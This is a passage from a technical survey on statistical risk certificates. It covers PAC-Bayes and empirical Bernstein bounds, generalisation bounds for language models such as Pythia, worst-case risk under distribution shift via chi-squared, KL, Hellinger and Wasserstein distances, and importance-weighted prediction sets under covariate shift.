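In their synthetic experiments, the true relationship was an S-shaped curve with little noise, and the model was a straight-line fit. The absolute errors were therefore fairly large but similar to each other, which favours a variance-based bound. The variance-based bound was tighter than PAC-Bayes-kl with about 1,000 or more examples. They also tested linear regression on three data sets from the UCI repository. The last column of the table adds a plain Hoeffding certificate on one held-out fifth of the data, calculated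 from their average test losses.

| Data set | Examples | Features | Training loss | PAC-Bayes-kl | PAC-Bayes empirical Bernstein | Held-out Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 11 | 0.106 | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.140 |
| Parkinson's telemonitoring | 5,875 | 16 | 0.188 | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.224 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 8 | 0.110 | 0.242 | 0.264 | 0.196 |

The prior was uniform over a ball of weight vectors, and ρ was uniform over a ball with a tenth of the radius. The divergence is therefore d ln 10 for d features, or 18 for the concrete data. That dataset has so few examples that the terms of order 1/n outweigh the benefit of a small variance. The held-out certificate is the lowest in all three cases, although it does not use the variance and is computed from only a fifth of the data. PAC-Bayes bounds, however, let the model train on all the data.

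### The unexpected Bernstein bound

Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj proposed a simpler PAC-Bayes bound in 2019. Its single-predictor version, as Seldin presents it, holds for losses of at most 1 and any λ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance:

R ≤ R_n + (ψ(λ)/λ) × S_n + ln(1/δ)/(λn)

Here S_n is the average squared loss and ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ, as in the closed-form betting interval. The formula is that interval with a constant bet and a prediction of zero for every loss. The PAC-Bayes version differs only in adding KL(ρ‖π) to ln(1/δ). To choose λ after seeing the data, Mhammedi and colleagues use a grid of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the grid has five values, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(5/δ).

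For the million candidates above, the margin for a zero-one loss with an error rate of 1% is 0.0075, compared with 0.010 from Maurer and Pontil's bound. For a graded loss with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, the margin is 0.015, compared with 0.010 from Maurer and Pontil's bound, because the loss's average square is five times its variance. In their full PAC-Bayes bound, Mhammedi and colleagues avoid this by comparing each predictor's losses with those of a predictor trained on another part of the data. The squared differences are small when training is stable, even if the losses are large.

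The error can shrink faster, like 1/n, under a related condition: the variance of the excess loss over the best predictor must be at most a constant times its mean (*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). Another limitation is that the certificate applies to a random draw from ρ, while people usually deploy one model. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) converts it into a certificate for the model at the mean of ρ by adding a penalty for the difference between that model and the random draw.

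With dependent data, the rate at which the dependence fades over time is also unknown. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) points out that an estimate of this rate is useless in a certificate without a confidence interval.

### A bound for language models

Language models are a hard case for all these methods. A model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, so its losses on different tokens are dependent. Treating whole documents as independent examples avoids this, but modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Existing document-level bounds require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruins its performance.

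Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, use single tokens instead and bound the tokenwise risk. At each position in the training text, the preceding tokens are held fixed and the expected log loss is taken over the tokens that could have come next. The tokenwise risk is the average of these expected losses over all D positions.

For token k, let ℓ_k be the loss and p_k a prediction of it that uses only the earlier tokens. Assume that ℓ_k exceeds p_k by less than Δ, and let A_k = (p_k − ℓ_k)/Δ. For a grid of values s between 0 and 1, the margin is

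Δ × min over s of [ C + average of v(sA_k) ] / s, where v(x) = x − ln(1 + x)

and C is the complexity per token. Finzi and colleagues write this margin as ΔC + Σ√C. The quantity Σ measures how far the losses are from their predictions, and it is at most twice the root mean square of the differences. In practice it was about a fifth of that limit.

They set p_k to the model's expected loss, which is the average loss if the next token were drawn from the model's own probabilities. This value replaces the unknown conditional mean. As with the betting intervals, a poor prediction loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

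The 2021 intervals of Howard and colleagues, which apply to such dependent sequences and are based on squared distances from predictions made in advance, already had a variance term that the user can compute from the data. Finzi and colleagues believe that their bound is the first of this kind, but it is a refinement. It keeps the gambler's exact factors, since ln(1 + x) = x − v(x), and its use of the model's own expected loss suits language models well.

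To cover the choice of model, Finzi and colleagues give each possible model a share of δ that depends on its compressed size. A model with a code of B bits gets a share of 2^(−B). These shares add up to at most 1 if no code is the beginning of another. For N parameters stored at b bits each, the complexity is

C = (N/D) × b ln 2 + (1/D) × ln(|K|/δ)

where |K| is the number of grid values for s. The second part is negligible for billions of tokens. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best use of a fixed computing budget, imply about 20 training tokens per parameter. C is then b ln 2/20 whatever the size of the model.

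To cap the log loss, Finzi and colleagues also mix in a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The best weight for the uniform part is about C/(1 + C). Their worked example has a vocabulary of 50,000 and three bits per parameter, so C is about 1/9 and the weight is about a tenth. The terms, in nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token, are:

| Term | Formula | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
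| Complexity times the loss of a random guess | C ln\|V\| | 1.22 |
| Loss variation | Σ√C | 0.03 |
| Smoothing | √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Loss added by rounding the parameters | | 0.10 |

The bound is about 1.8 nats above the training loss of about 2 nats. It is informative, because a random guess has a loss of 11 nats, but a gap of 1.8 nats still corresponds to a factor of six in the typical probability assigned to the correct token.

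The first term is the largest, and it does not depend on the variance. Using the observed variance still tightens the bound. An earlier tokenwise bound, which used Azuma's inequality (the equivalent of Hoeffding's for such sequences), has a margin of at least √(C/2) × ln|V|, or 2.6 nats here. The first two terms in the table replace that margin and total about 1.3 nats. Maurer and Pontil's constants would not have helped even with independent tokens, because C is above 0.09, where Hoeffding's bound is tighter than theirs at any variance.

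The smoothing term is larger than necessary. Finzi and colleagues suspect that a better treatment of unbounded losses could remove its √C scaling. Their proof already contains a sharper expression, C ln(1/C) + (1 + C) ln(1 + C), which they simplify to √(2C). In the example, the sharper expression gives 0.36 instead of 0.47, and it shrinks almost as fast as C. The loss variation term would still shrink only like √C unless Σ also went to zero.

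### Results on the Pythia models

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. They chose checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter, rounded the parameters to four bits, and set δ to 0.01. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because the rounding failed on it. For the two smallest models, they had to interpolate between checkpoints. They estimated the losses from 10,000 random positions in the training text and used Hoeffding's bound to allow for the sampling error.

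The certificate and the training loss both improved with model size. The loss variation Σ followed the curve 0.27 + 8337N^(−0.54). By this formula, Σ√C falls from about 0.28 nats for the smallest model to 0.12 for one with 6.9 billion parameters. The rounding loss also fell. But at four bits the complexity and smoothing terms total about 2 nats at every size, so only the bound's smaller terms support the paper's claim that larger models have smaller generalisation gaps.

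To show that C itself should fall, Finzi and colleagues estimate how much information training transfers into the model. They add up how far the loss on each new token during training was above the final model's loss on it. This total grew roughly like √N, while the number of stored bits grows like N. For the Pythia models, the total gave a worse bound than the stored bits did, but the curves cross at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. The bound from this total is an estimate and not a certificate, because a strict bound would need a lower limit on the information left in the data once the model is known, and the final loss only gives an upper limit.

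*Requential Coding* (2026) uses the same bound with shorter model codes, which are built with self-generated training data. For a model with 247 million parameters, trained on the amount of data given by the Chinchilla scaling rule, the certified gap on web text was only 0.26 nats. With the training data fixed at two billion tokens, the certified loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Bounds based on rounding an ordinary model's parameters got worse as the model grew.

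Tokenwise risk is measured by redrawing only the next token, with every context kept from the training text. It therefore does not cover new documents or text that the model writes itself, where one poor token becomes part of the context for the next. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a PAC-Bayes bound on the accuracy of generated answers, for models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. It treats the randomness in generation as noise drawn independently of the model, so that an answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model. The bound has one part for the sampling of prompts and another for the sampling of answers.

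## Worst-case risk within a set distance of the source distribution

The certificates so far apply to the distribution P that produced the data. Suppose the user will run the predictor on another distribution Q and knows only that Q lies within a stated distance of P. The worst-case risk is the largest risk over all distributions within that distance of P, so an upper bound on it is a certificate for Q, whatever form the shift takes.

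### The chi-squared bound

Let R_Q be the risk under Q. It equals the average of vℓ under P, where v is the likelihood ratio, so R_Q − R is the average of (v − 1)ℓ under P. Since v has mean 1, subtracting the constant R from ℓ changes nothing:

R_Q − R = E_P[ (v − 1)(ℓ − R) ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (v − 1)² is the variance of v under P, which is the chi-squared divergence χ², and the average of (ℓ − R)² is σ². Therefore

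R_Q ≤ R + √( χ²σ² )

In Pournaderi's example of a growing subgroup, the χ² divergence is 0.2. A shift of that size raises the risk by at most 0.045 if the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1. If we know only that the loss lies in [0,1], we have to assume a standard deviation of 1/2, and the bound on the increase becomes 0.22.

The two sides are equal when v − 1 is proportional to ℓ − R. The worst Q therefore raises or lowers each example's weight in proportion to how far its loss is above or below average. If every example has the same loss, reweighting cannot change the risk. For the zero-one loss, the worst Q makes all mistakes more common by the same factor, and the bound is exact until the risk reaches 1. A classifier with an error rate of 5% under P can have one of up to 14.7% under Q when χ² is 0.2.

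### Kullback–Leibler bounds

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), or KL for short, is the average of ln v under Q. The inequality behind the PAC-Bayes bounds also holds for distributions over data. For every λ > 0, it gives

λ(R_Q − R) ≤ KL + ln E_P[ exp(λ(ℓ − R)) ]

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's lemmas limit the expectation on the right. If the loss is sub-Gaussian with proxy s, the logarithm is at most λ²s²/2, and the best λ gives

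R_Q ≤ R + s√( 2 KL )

For a loss in [0,1], Bernstein's lemma gives

R_Q ≤ R + √( 2σ² KL ) + KL/3

At a KL divergence of 0.1, the sub-Gaussian bound with s = 1/2 allows the risk to rise by 0.22, and the Bernstein bound with σ = 0.1 allows it to rise by 0.078.

Both formulas are margins from earlier certificates, with ln(1/δ)/n replaced by KL. At δ = 0.05, a shift with KL = 0.1 adds as much to the certificate as the sampling error of a test set with only 30 examples. Collecting more source data does not reduce the amount added by the shift.

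In *How biased is your model?*, Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017) derive the sub-Gaussian bound and show that it cannot be improved for normally distributed losses. Their formula for a loss with a known range is twice as large as their argument requires. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) gives the correct value, √(KL/2), for a loss in [0,1] and uses it to account for changes in the mix of environments a model is used in.

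Gourgoulias and colleagues call the chi-squared bound the Chapman–Robbins inequality and object that it scales poorly with the number of variables. Suppose an input consists of 100 independent parts, each of which shifts by a chi-squared divergence of 0.1. The chi-squared divergence of the whole input is then 1.1^100 − 1, or nearly 14,000, while its KL divergence is at most 9.5. If the loss is an average of 100 losses in [0,1], one for each part, its proxy s is 0.05. The KL bound then allows the loss to rise by at most 0.22, while the chi-squared bound, with a standard deviation of 0.05, allows a rise of 5.9.

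The Bernstein version comes from research on reinforcement learning. Talebi and Maillard (2018) proved it with a last term of 2KL/3 in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs*, and *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves it with KL/3. The later paper also points out a mistake in the earlier one, which stated that an average can fall by at most √(2σ² KL), with no last term. Applied to accuracy, this formula would limit how far an error rate can rise. But if mistakes become more common and the error rate rises from 10% to 50%, KL is 0.51 and the formula allows a rise of only 0.30. Adding KL/3 raises the limit to 0.47, which is above the actual rise of 0.40.

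For the zero-one loss, the exact worst case is the largest error rate q for which kl(q‖R) is at most KL. With R = 5% and KL = 0.1, the exact worst case is 17.3%, while the Bernstein version gives 18.1% and the range alone gives 27.4%. For graded losses, Gourgoulias and colleagues also use Bennett's lemma, which accounts for the mean but requires a numerical search. If the mean loss is 0.05 and σ is 0.1, the lemma lowers the bound on the rise in loss from 0.078 to 0.070.

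The divergence affects which shifts the certificate covers. Under the worst-case KL shift, v is proportional to exp(cℓ) for some constant c, so high-loss examples can become far more common. Under the worst-case chi-squared shift, v grows only linearly with the loss. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) describes the same contrast for shifts between categories of data and recommends choosing the divergence according to how concentrated the user expects the shift to be.

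### Sampling error and shift

The user has to estimate both R and σ from a sample. Maurer and Pontil's certificate already includes an upper limit on σ, so the shift term can use this limit without any additional share of δ. Let L again be ln(2/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q whose chi-squared divergence from P is at most χ² satisfies

R_Q ≤ R_n + √( 2V_nL/n ) + 7L/(3(n − 1)) + √χ² × [ √V_n + √( 2L/(n − 1) ) ]

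The following table gives the sampling margin and the shift term for a sample standard deviation of 0.1, χ² = 0.2 and δ = 0.05.

| Examples | Sampling margin | Shift term |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0.057 |
| 100,000 | 0.0009 | 0.049 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.045 |

The variance affects both terms, but only the sampling margin vanishes as the sample grows. With 100,000 examples, the shift term accounts for 98% of the amount added to R_n. Halving σ would nearly halve that amount, while collecting ten times as much data would hardly change it.

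Uncertainty about σ also matters more here than in a certificate for P, where the allowance for a low sample variance shrinks like 1/n. Here the allowance is multiplied by √χ², so it shrinks only like 1/√n, and with 1,000 examples it nearly doubles the shift term. Sharper limits on the variance, such as those of Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, are therefore more useful here. For the zero-one loss, the exact binomial limit on the error rate also gives a limit on σ, as long as that error limit is below 50%.

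### The Hellinger certificate

If some input is possible under Q but impossible under P, the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences are both infinite. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, allow for such inputs by using the Hellinger distance H. For distributions with densities p and q,

H² = 1 − ∫ √(pq)

The Hellinger distance H(P, Q) is 0 when P and Q are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. The Hellinger ball of radius ρ around P contains every Q with H(P, Q) at most ρ.

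The proof treats √p and √q as vectors of length 1. Their inner product is ∫ √(pq), so it equals the cosine of the angle θ between them, and at distance ρ this cosine is 1 − ρ². For a loss in [0,1], let f = 1 − ℓ, which has mean a = 1 − R and standard deviation σ under P. Weber and colleagues then consider the Gram matrix of √q, √p and f√p, which lists the inner products of these three vectors. The determinant of a Gram matrix is never negative. In this case the condition becomes

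∫ f√(pq) ≥ a cos θ − σ sin θ

Geometrically, the vector f√p has a component of length a along √p and a component of length σ perpendicular to it. Turning √p by an angle θ reduces its inner product with f√p most when the turn is directly away from the perpendicular component.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the same integral is at most √(a(1 − R_Q)). Combining the two limits gives

R_Q ≤ 1 − (a cos θ − σ sin θ)² / a

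as long as the bracket is not negative, which limits the radius. Weber and colleagues write the result in the expanded form

R_Q ≤ R + 2σ sin θ cos θ + sin²θ × [ 1 − R − σ²/(1 − R) ]

with cos θ = 1 − ρ² and sin²θ = ρ²(2 − ρ²). For small ρ, the second term is about 2.8ρσ. The last term remains even if the loss never varies under P, because Q can put up to sin²θ of its probability on inputs that never occur under P, where the loss may be 1. At ρ = 0.1, that is about 2% of the probability.

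The formula depends on the predictor only through the mean, variance and largest value of its loss, so the predictor can be a black box of any size. No bound that uses only these three numbers can be lower, because for any mean and variance there is a two-valued loss that attains the bound.

When a classifier's error rate is 5% and the radius is 0.1, σ is 0.218, cos θ is 0.99 and sin²θ is 0.0199. The three terms are 0.050, 0.061 and 0.018, so the certified error rate is their sum, 12.9%.

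This is the exact worst case for the zero-one loss, which follows from writing the error rate under P as sin²α. If Q makes all mistakes more common by one factor and all correct predictions less common by another, and its error rate is sin²β, then the angle between √p and √q is β − α. Any other Q with the same error rate is at least as far from P. For an error rate of 5% under P, α is 12.9°. A radius of 0.1 allows an angle of 8.1°, so the error rate can reach sin²(21.0°), which is 12.9%, or 2.6 times the rate under P.

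For a finite sample, Weber and colleagues compute upper bounds on R with Hoeffding's inequality and on σ with Maurer and Pontil's, each with failure probability δ/2, and put both into the formula. With 50 mistakes in 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the upper bounds are 9.3% for the error rate and 0.304 for σ, which give a certificate of 19.4% at radius 0.1. Their printed finite-sample formula leaves out Hoeffding's margin for the mean, so it is better to substitute the two bounds directly.

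Weber and colleagues suggest that a variance-based bound on the mean could improve the result. Replacing Hoeffding's bound with the empirical Bernstein bound lowers the certificate to 17.9% without using more of δ. For the zero-one loss, the exact binomial limit, 6.3% here, is better still. The worst-case error rate depends only on the error rate under P, so this one limit is enough, and the certificate drops to 14.8%.

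### Tests on image and text classifiers

Weber and colleagues computed certificates for two image classifiers, EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), and for two language models, BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to decide how one sentence bears on the other. They set δ to 0.01 and used both the zero-one loss and a graded loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. The certificates were informative in all these cases, and Weber and colleagues present the ImageNet result as the first of its kind. But if they used the printed formula in their computations, the upper limits are too low by about 0.036 for Yelp and about 0.016 for SNLI.

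To compare the certificates with actual errors, the team generated 100,000 random changes in the class frequencies of CIFAR-10 and Yelp, some of which removed classes or added new ones. For label shift, the Hellinger distance depends only on the class frequencies, so they could compute it exactly. The observed error rates stayed well within the certified limits, partly because random shifts are rarely the worst possible and partly because the certificate covers every shift of a given size, including those that change the inputs within a class.

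The example of the disease that goes from 1% to 5% of patients shows how large this second effect can be. The table gives the size of this shift in each measure and the worst-case error rate of a classifier whose error rate under P is 5%.

| Measure | Size of the shift | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.16 | 13.8% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.041 | 12.4% |
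| Hellinger distance | 0.089 | 11.8% |

If only the frequency of the disease changes, the error rate cannot exceed 8.8%, and it reaches that value only if the classifier is wrong about every ill patient. The general certificates are higher because they also cover shifts that make mistakes more common among healthy patients.

The Colored MNIST experiment came closer to the worst case. In the training data, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and the test data had the colours reversed. The classifier learned to rely on colour, so it was perfect on the training data and failed on the test data. Weber and colleagues then mixed the two distributions, with a share γ of training data. Since the distributions do not overlap, the Hellinger distance between the training data and the mixture is √(1 − √γ). The bound for a classifier that makes no mistakes under P is then 1 − γ. The certificates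 were quite tight because this is also the true error rate if the classifier is wrong on every digit with reversed colours.

The same method certifies the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. The loss depends on a pair of examples, so a shift of 0.1 in each class can become a shift of 0.141 in the distribution of pairs. Weber and colleagues tested this on two classes from ImageNet (water ouzels and stoves) and two from CIFAR-10 (birds and horses). The finite-sample bounds require independent pairs, so each example should appear in only one pair.

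Later papers apply such bounds to more complicated systems. *C-RAG* (2024) uses the Hellinger bound to certify language models that look up documents before answering. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) treats each client in a network, such as a hospital, as a draw from a distribution over clients, and bounds the risk when this distribution shifts, so the number of clients limits the precision of the certificate.

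### Certificates based on Lipschitz constants

A different approach measures how far the inputs move. The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one into the other. If the loss changes by at most c per unit of distance, so that c is a Lipschitz constant of the loss, then

R_Q ≤ R + cW

This bound requires a valid c rather than the variance of the loss. The zero-one loss has no valid c because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. Weber and colleagues note that even for smooth losses, computing the smallest valid c for a common type of neural network is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid c, but the product can be large. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is 1,024, and a shift of 0.01 adds about 10 to the certificate.

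Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates, from Sinha and colleagues (2018) and Cranko and colleagues (2021). The data formed two round clusters in the plane, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the shift moved all points by the same vector. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues soon became useless as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein certificates also got looser as the network became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

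This test favours the Hellinger distance because the clusters are wide, so moving them by 0.28 gives a Hellinger distance of only 0.1. If the clusters were a tenth as wide, the same movement would give a distance of 0.80, and the certified upper bound on error for a classifier with a 5% error rate would be 98%. The Wasserstein distance would still be 0.28. Hellinger certificates are therefore better suited to shifts that change how common different inputs are, and Wasserstein certificates to shifts that move every input slightly.

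*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes obtaining c from neural network verifiers, which are programs that compute guaranteed limits on a network's output. The paper multiplies a Lipschitz constant for the network by one for the loss. It assumes covariate shift, but the certificate can fail even then because the correct label may change as the input moves.

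For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let the label be 1 when x is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and let the predictor always return 0. Its mean absolute error is 0.5. Moving all inputs between 0.4 and 0.5 up by 0.1 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 and raises the error to 0.6. But the certificate stays at 0.5, because a constant predictor has a Lipschitz constant of zero. The certificate fails here because its proof compares the predictions at two inputs using the same label distribution for both. The bound is valid if the inputs move by at most W on average and each keeps its label, as when a camera lens gets dirty.

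*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a bound that does not need the Lipschitz assumption. The bound depends instead on a covering number, the number of small balls needed to cover the input space. This number grows quickly with the dimension of the data.

### Choosing the radius

All of these certificates require the user to supply a radius, and data from P alone cannot show how large it should be. If the true shift exceeds the radius, the guarantee does not apply. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) calls worst-case bounds "intractable without strong assumptions on what is observable".

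Under covariate shift, unlabelled inputs from Q could in principle reveal the Hellinger distance, but Weber and colleagues describe estimating it from realistic data as largely an open problem. Comparing two samples directly does not work for continuous data, because the samples have no points in common and so the distance between them is always 1.

Sometimes the target distribution does not exist yet. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) considers data that alternate between calm and crisis periods. The rise in risk is the increase in the share of crisis data multiplied by the difference between the risks in crisis and in calm. If the share rises from 10% to 30% and the error rate is 5% in calm periods and 25% in crises, the overall error rate rises by 4 percentage points. Poudel computed a penalty for this kind of shift on 25 years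 of global stock indices. When calculated with the share of crisis data that later occurred, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual gap between training and deployment. An estimate from the training period alone, which included past crises but gave no indication of when the next would come, had no significant correlation with the gap.

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) estimate how much shift to expect and then protect against every shift of that size. They apply this method to prediction sets, which list several possible labels, and test it on newly collected versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Poudel's results suggest that the method will be less reliable when future shifts depend on rare events.

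Another option is to calculate how large a shift the predictor can tolerate. A classifier with an error rate of 5% stays below 10% for every shift with a Hellinger distance under 0.068. The change in disease frequency in the table above has a distance of 0.089, so this calculation could not rule out an error rate above 10%. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) similarly avoids a fixed radius by giving a bound that grows with the distance from the data, at a rate called the fragility. The user still has to judge which shifts are plausible, but can do so after seeing the guarantees for a range of distances.

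When some target data are available, the algorithm in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) tests whether the moments of the target inputs (averages of their powers and products) match those of the source. Its guarantee depends on this test instead of an assumed radius. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) restricts the worst case by adding a second ball on the target side, which excludes distributions that are close to P but inconsistent with the target information. It gives bounds for Kullback–Leibler and Hellinger balls, but the target-side ball also needs a radius.

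*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) divides the shift into a change in the distribution of inputs and a change in the distribution of labels given the inputs. The method uses unlabelled target inputs to estimate the first change and corrects for it with likelihood ratios. Unlabelled inputs provide no information about the second change, so the method uses a worst-case radius for that part only.

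## Risk on a target distribution from reweighted or newly labelled data

A user who knows the likelihood ratio v does not have to guard against every shift of a given size, because source examples weighted by v can then estimate the risk under Q directly. To see why the weighting works, suppose there are finitely many possible examples z, with probabilities p(z) under P and q(z) under Q. Since v(z) is q(z)/p(z),

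E_P[vℓ] = Σ p(z) × (q(z)/p(z)) × ℓ(z) = Σ q(z)ℓ(z) = R_Q

The p(z) factors cancel, provided that p(z) is positive wherever q(z) is. Under covariate shift, v depends only on the input, so the user needs labels only from the source. Learning from logged decisions uses the same identity.

### What the weights cost

If the largest ratio is B, the weighted loss vℓ lies between 0 and B. Hoeffding's margin is therefore B times as large as before, and matching the old margin takes B² times as many examples. Maurer and Pontil's bound, applied to vℓ/B and multiplied by B, gives

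R_Q ≤ average of vℓ + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted losses. B now appears only in the last term, which shrinks like 1/n.

In Pournaderi's example of a subgroup that grows from 0.05% of the source to about 1% of the target, B is 21. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 2% both inside and outside the subgroup. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.26 and the empirical Bernstein margin is about 0.022. With 1,000 examples, the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.19, and nearly all of it comes from the last term. The size of that term is justified because about 61% of samples of 1,000 contain nobody from the subgroup, so their sample variance contains no information about how the classifier performs there.

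Both bounds need a finite B. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* weights the losses to extend its choice of threshold to shifted targets, and it also has to assume that the weights are bounded.

The effective sample size is the number of unweighted target examples that would estimate the risk about as precisely as the n weighted ones. The usual formula is n/(1 + χ²), or (Σv_i)²/Σv_i² when computed from a sample. In the subgroup example χ² is 0.2, so 1,000 source examples give about the same precision as 833 target examples. The effective sample size can fall very quickly as inputs get more complex, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that the variance of weighted risk estimates may rise sharply with the number of features. In the earlier example of an input with 100 independent parts, a million source examples give only the precision of 73 target examples.

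The usual formula ignores which examples the predictor gets wrong. For the zero-one loss, the variance of the weighted loss is exactly

R_Q × (v̄ − R_Q)

where v̄ is the average of v over the mistakes made under Q. For rare mistakes, n source examples are therefore worth about n/v̄ target examples. If mistakes are equally common at all values of v, v̄ is 1 + χ² and the usual formula is right. If all the mistakes fall in the subgroup, v̄ is 21 and the 1,000 examples are worth only about 48. The sample version of the formula can also mislead. When nobody from the subgroup is in the sample, all the weights are equal, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000.

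### Prediction sets under covariate shift

A prediction set contains every possible label whose score is at most a threshold τ, where the score measures how badly the label fits the input. If the label is a number, the score can be its distance from the model's prediction, which makes the set an interval. Miscoverage is the probability that the set leaves out the correct label, so it is the risk of a zero-one loss.

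The standard method aims for a miscoverage of α under Q. It weights each calibration score by v and picks the smallest τ for which the scores up to τ carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. This works on average over calibration samples, but a user has only one sample. In Pournaderi's simulations, the miscoverage exceeded α for about half of the samples. A certificate therefore needs a larger share, 1 − α + γ, with the safety margin γ large enough that the miscoverage exceeds α with probability at most δ.

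One way to account for the data determining τ is to prove a bound that holds for every threshold at once. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) do this in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*. Their bound contains an unspecified constant, so it describes how fast the error shrinks but cannot certify an actual set.

Pournaderi's new proof needs only one concentration inequality. Let q be the threshold whose miscoverage under Q is exactly α. The user does not know q, but it is a fixed number that does not depend on the sample. If the chosen τ has a miscoverage above α, then τ must be below q. The scores up to τ carry at least a share 1 − α + γ of the weight, so the scores below q do too. In symbols, with S_i for the score of the correct label of example i,

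Σ v_i × ( 1{S_i < q} − (1 − α + γ) ) ≥ 0

where 1{S_i < q} is 1 if S_i is below q and 0 otherwise. Each term of this sum has mean −γ, because weighting by v turns averages under P into averages under Q. So the certificate can fail only if a sum of n independent, bounded terms exceeds its mean by at least nγ, and Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality limits the probability of that.

With B = 4 and both α and δ at 5%, Hoeffding's inequality needs at least 9,600 calibration points to give a γ below α. With fewer, the required share reaches 100% and the set has to contain every label. Bernstein's inequality needs only 1,100 points, even if the variance is the largest that B allows.

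One can reduce the variance further by looking at how v is distributed. The variance depends mainly on v among the target examples that the set fails to cover, which make up a share α of the target. At worst, these are the examples with the largest ratios. In the subgroup example, the 5% of the target with the largest ratios consists of the subgroup, at 21, and other people, at 0.99. The average is 5.2. Pournaderi's variance proxy is

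σ_α² = α²(1 + χ²) + (1 − 2α)Λ, where Λ = α × 5.2 = 0.26

which comes to 0.24. A bound that uses only B has α(1 − α)B in its place, which is 1.0. In large samples, the smaller proxy halves the safety margin.

Pournaderi also proves that some of this error is unavoidable. For any rule that chooses a threshold, there is a distribution of scores for which the miscoverage differs from α by an amount of order √((1 + χ²)α(1 − α)/n), with probability at least 1/4. It is not known whether another method could avoid the error that comes from assuming that the uncovered examples have the largest ratios.

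### Rejection sampling and learn-then-test

Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, turn the source sample into a smaller target sample by keeping each calibration point with probability v/B. The kept points are an independent sample from Q, so the exact binomial limit applies to them without weights. However, only about n/B points remain, which is 238 out of 5,000 in the subgroup example.

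The result also depends on chance. Pournaderi reran the method 300 times on one fixed calibration set of 5,000 points, and the actual coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8% for a target of 95%. The guarantee no longer holds if someone reruns the method until it produces a small prediction set.

*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends the learn-then-test method. The method goes through a fixed list of thresholds, starting with the most cautious, and uses the weighted losses to test whether the target risk is acceptable at each one. It stops at the first threshold that fails. Because the order is fixed in advance, each test can use all of δ.

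One possible test uses the empirical Bernstein bound on the weighted loss. At B = 21, n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound's last term is 0.036, which uses up most of a 5% allowance. In Pournaderi's argument, the corresponding term contains αB instead of B, because a calibration point with a score below q can raise the sum by at most αv. Almeida and colleagues prefer a test based on betting, which Pournaderi did not evaluate.

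### Clipping large ratios

Another way to deal with a large B is to replace v by min(v, B′) for some smaller B′. This omits part of the target distribution. For a loss in [0,1], the weighted average then falls short of the target risk by at most

E_P[ max(v − B′, 0) ]

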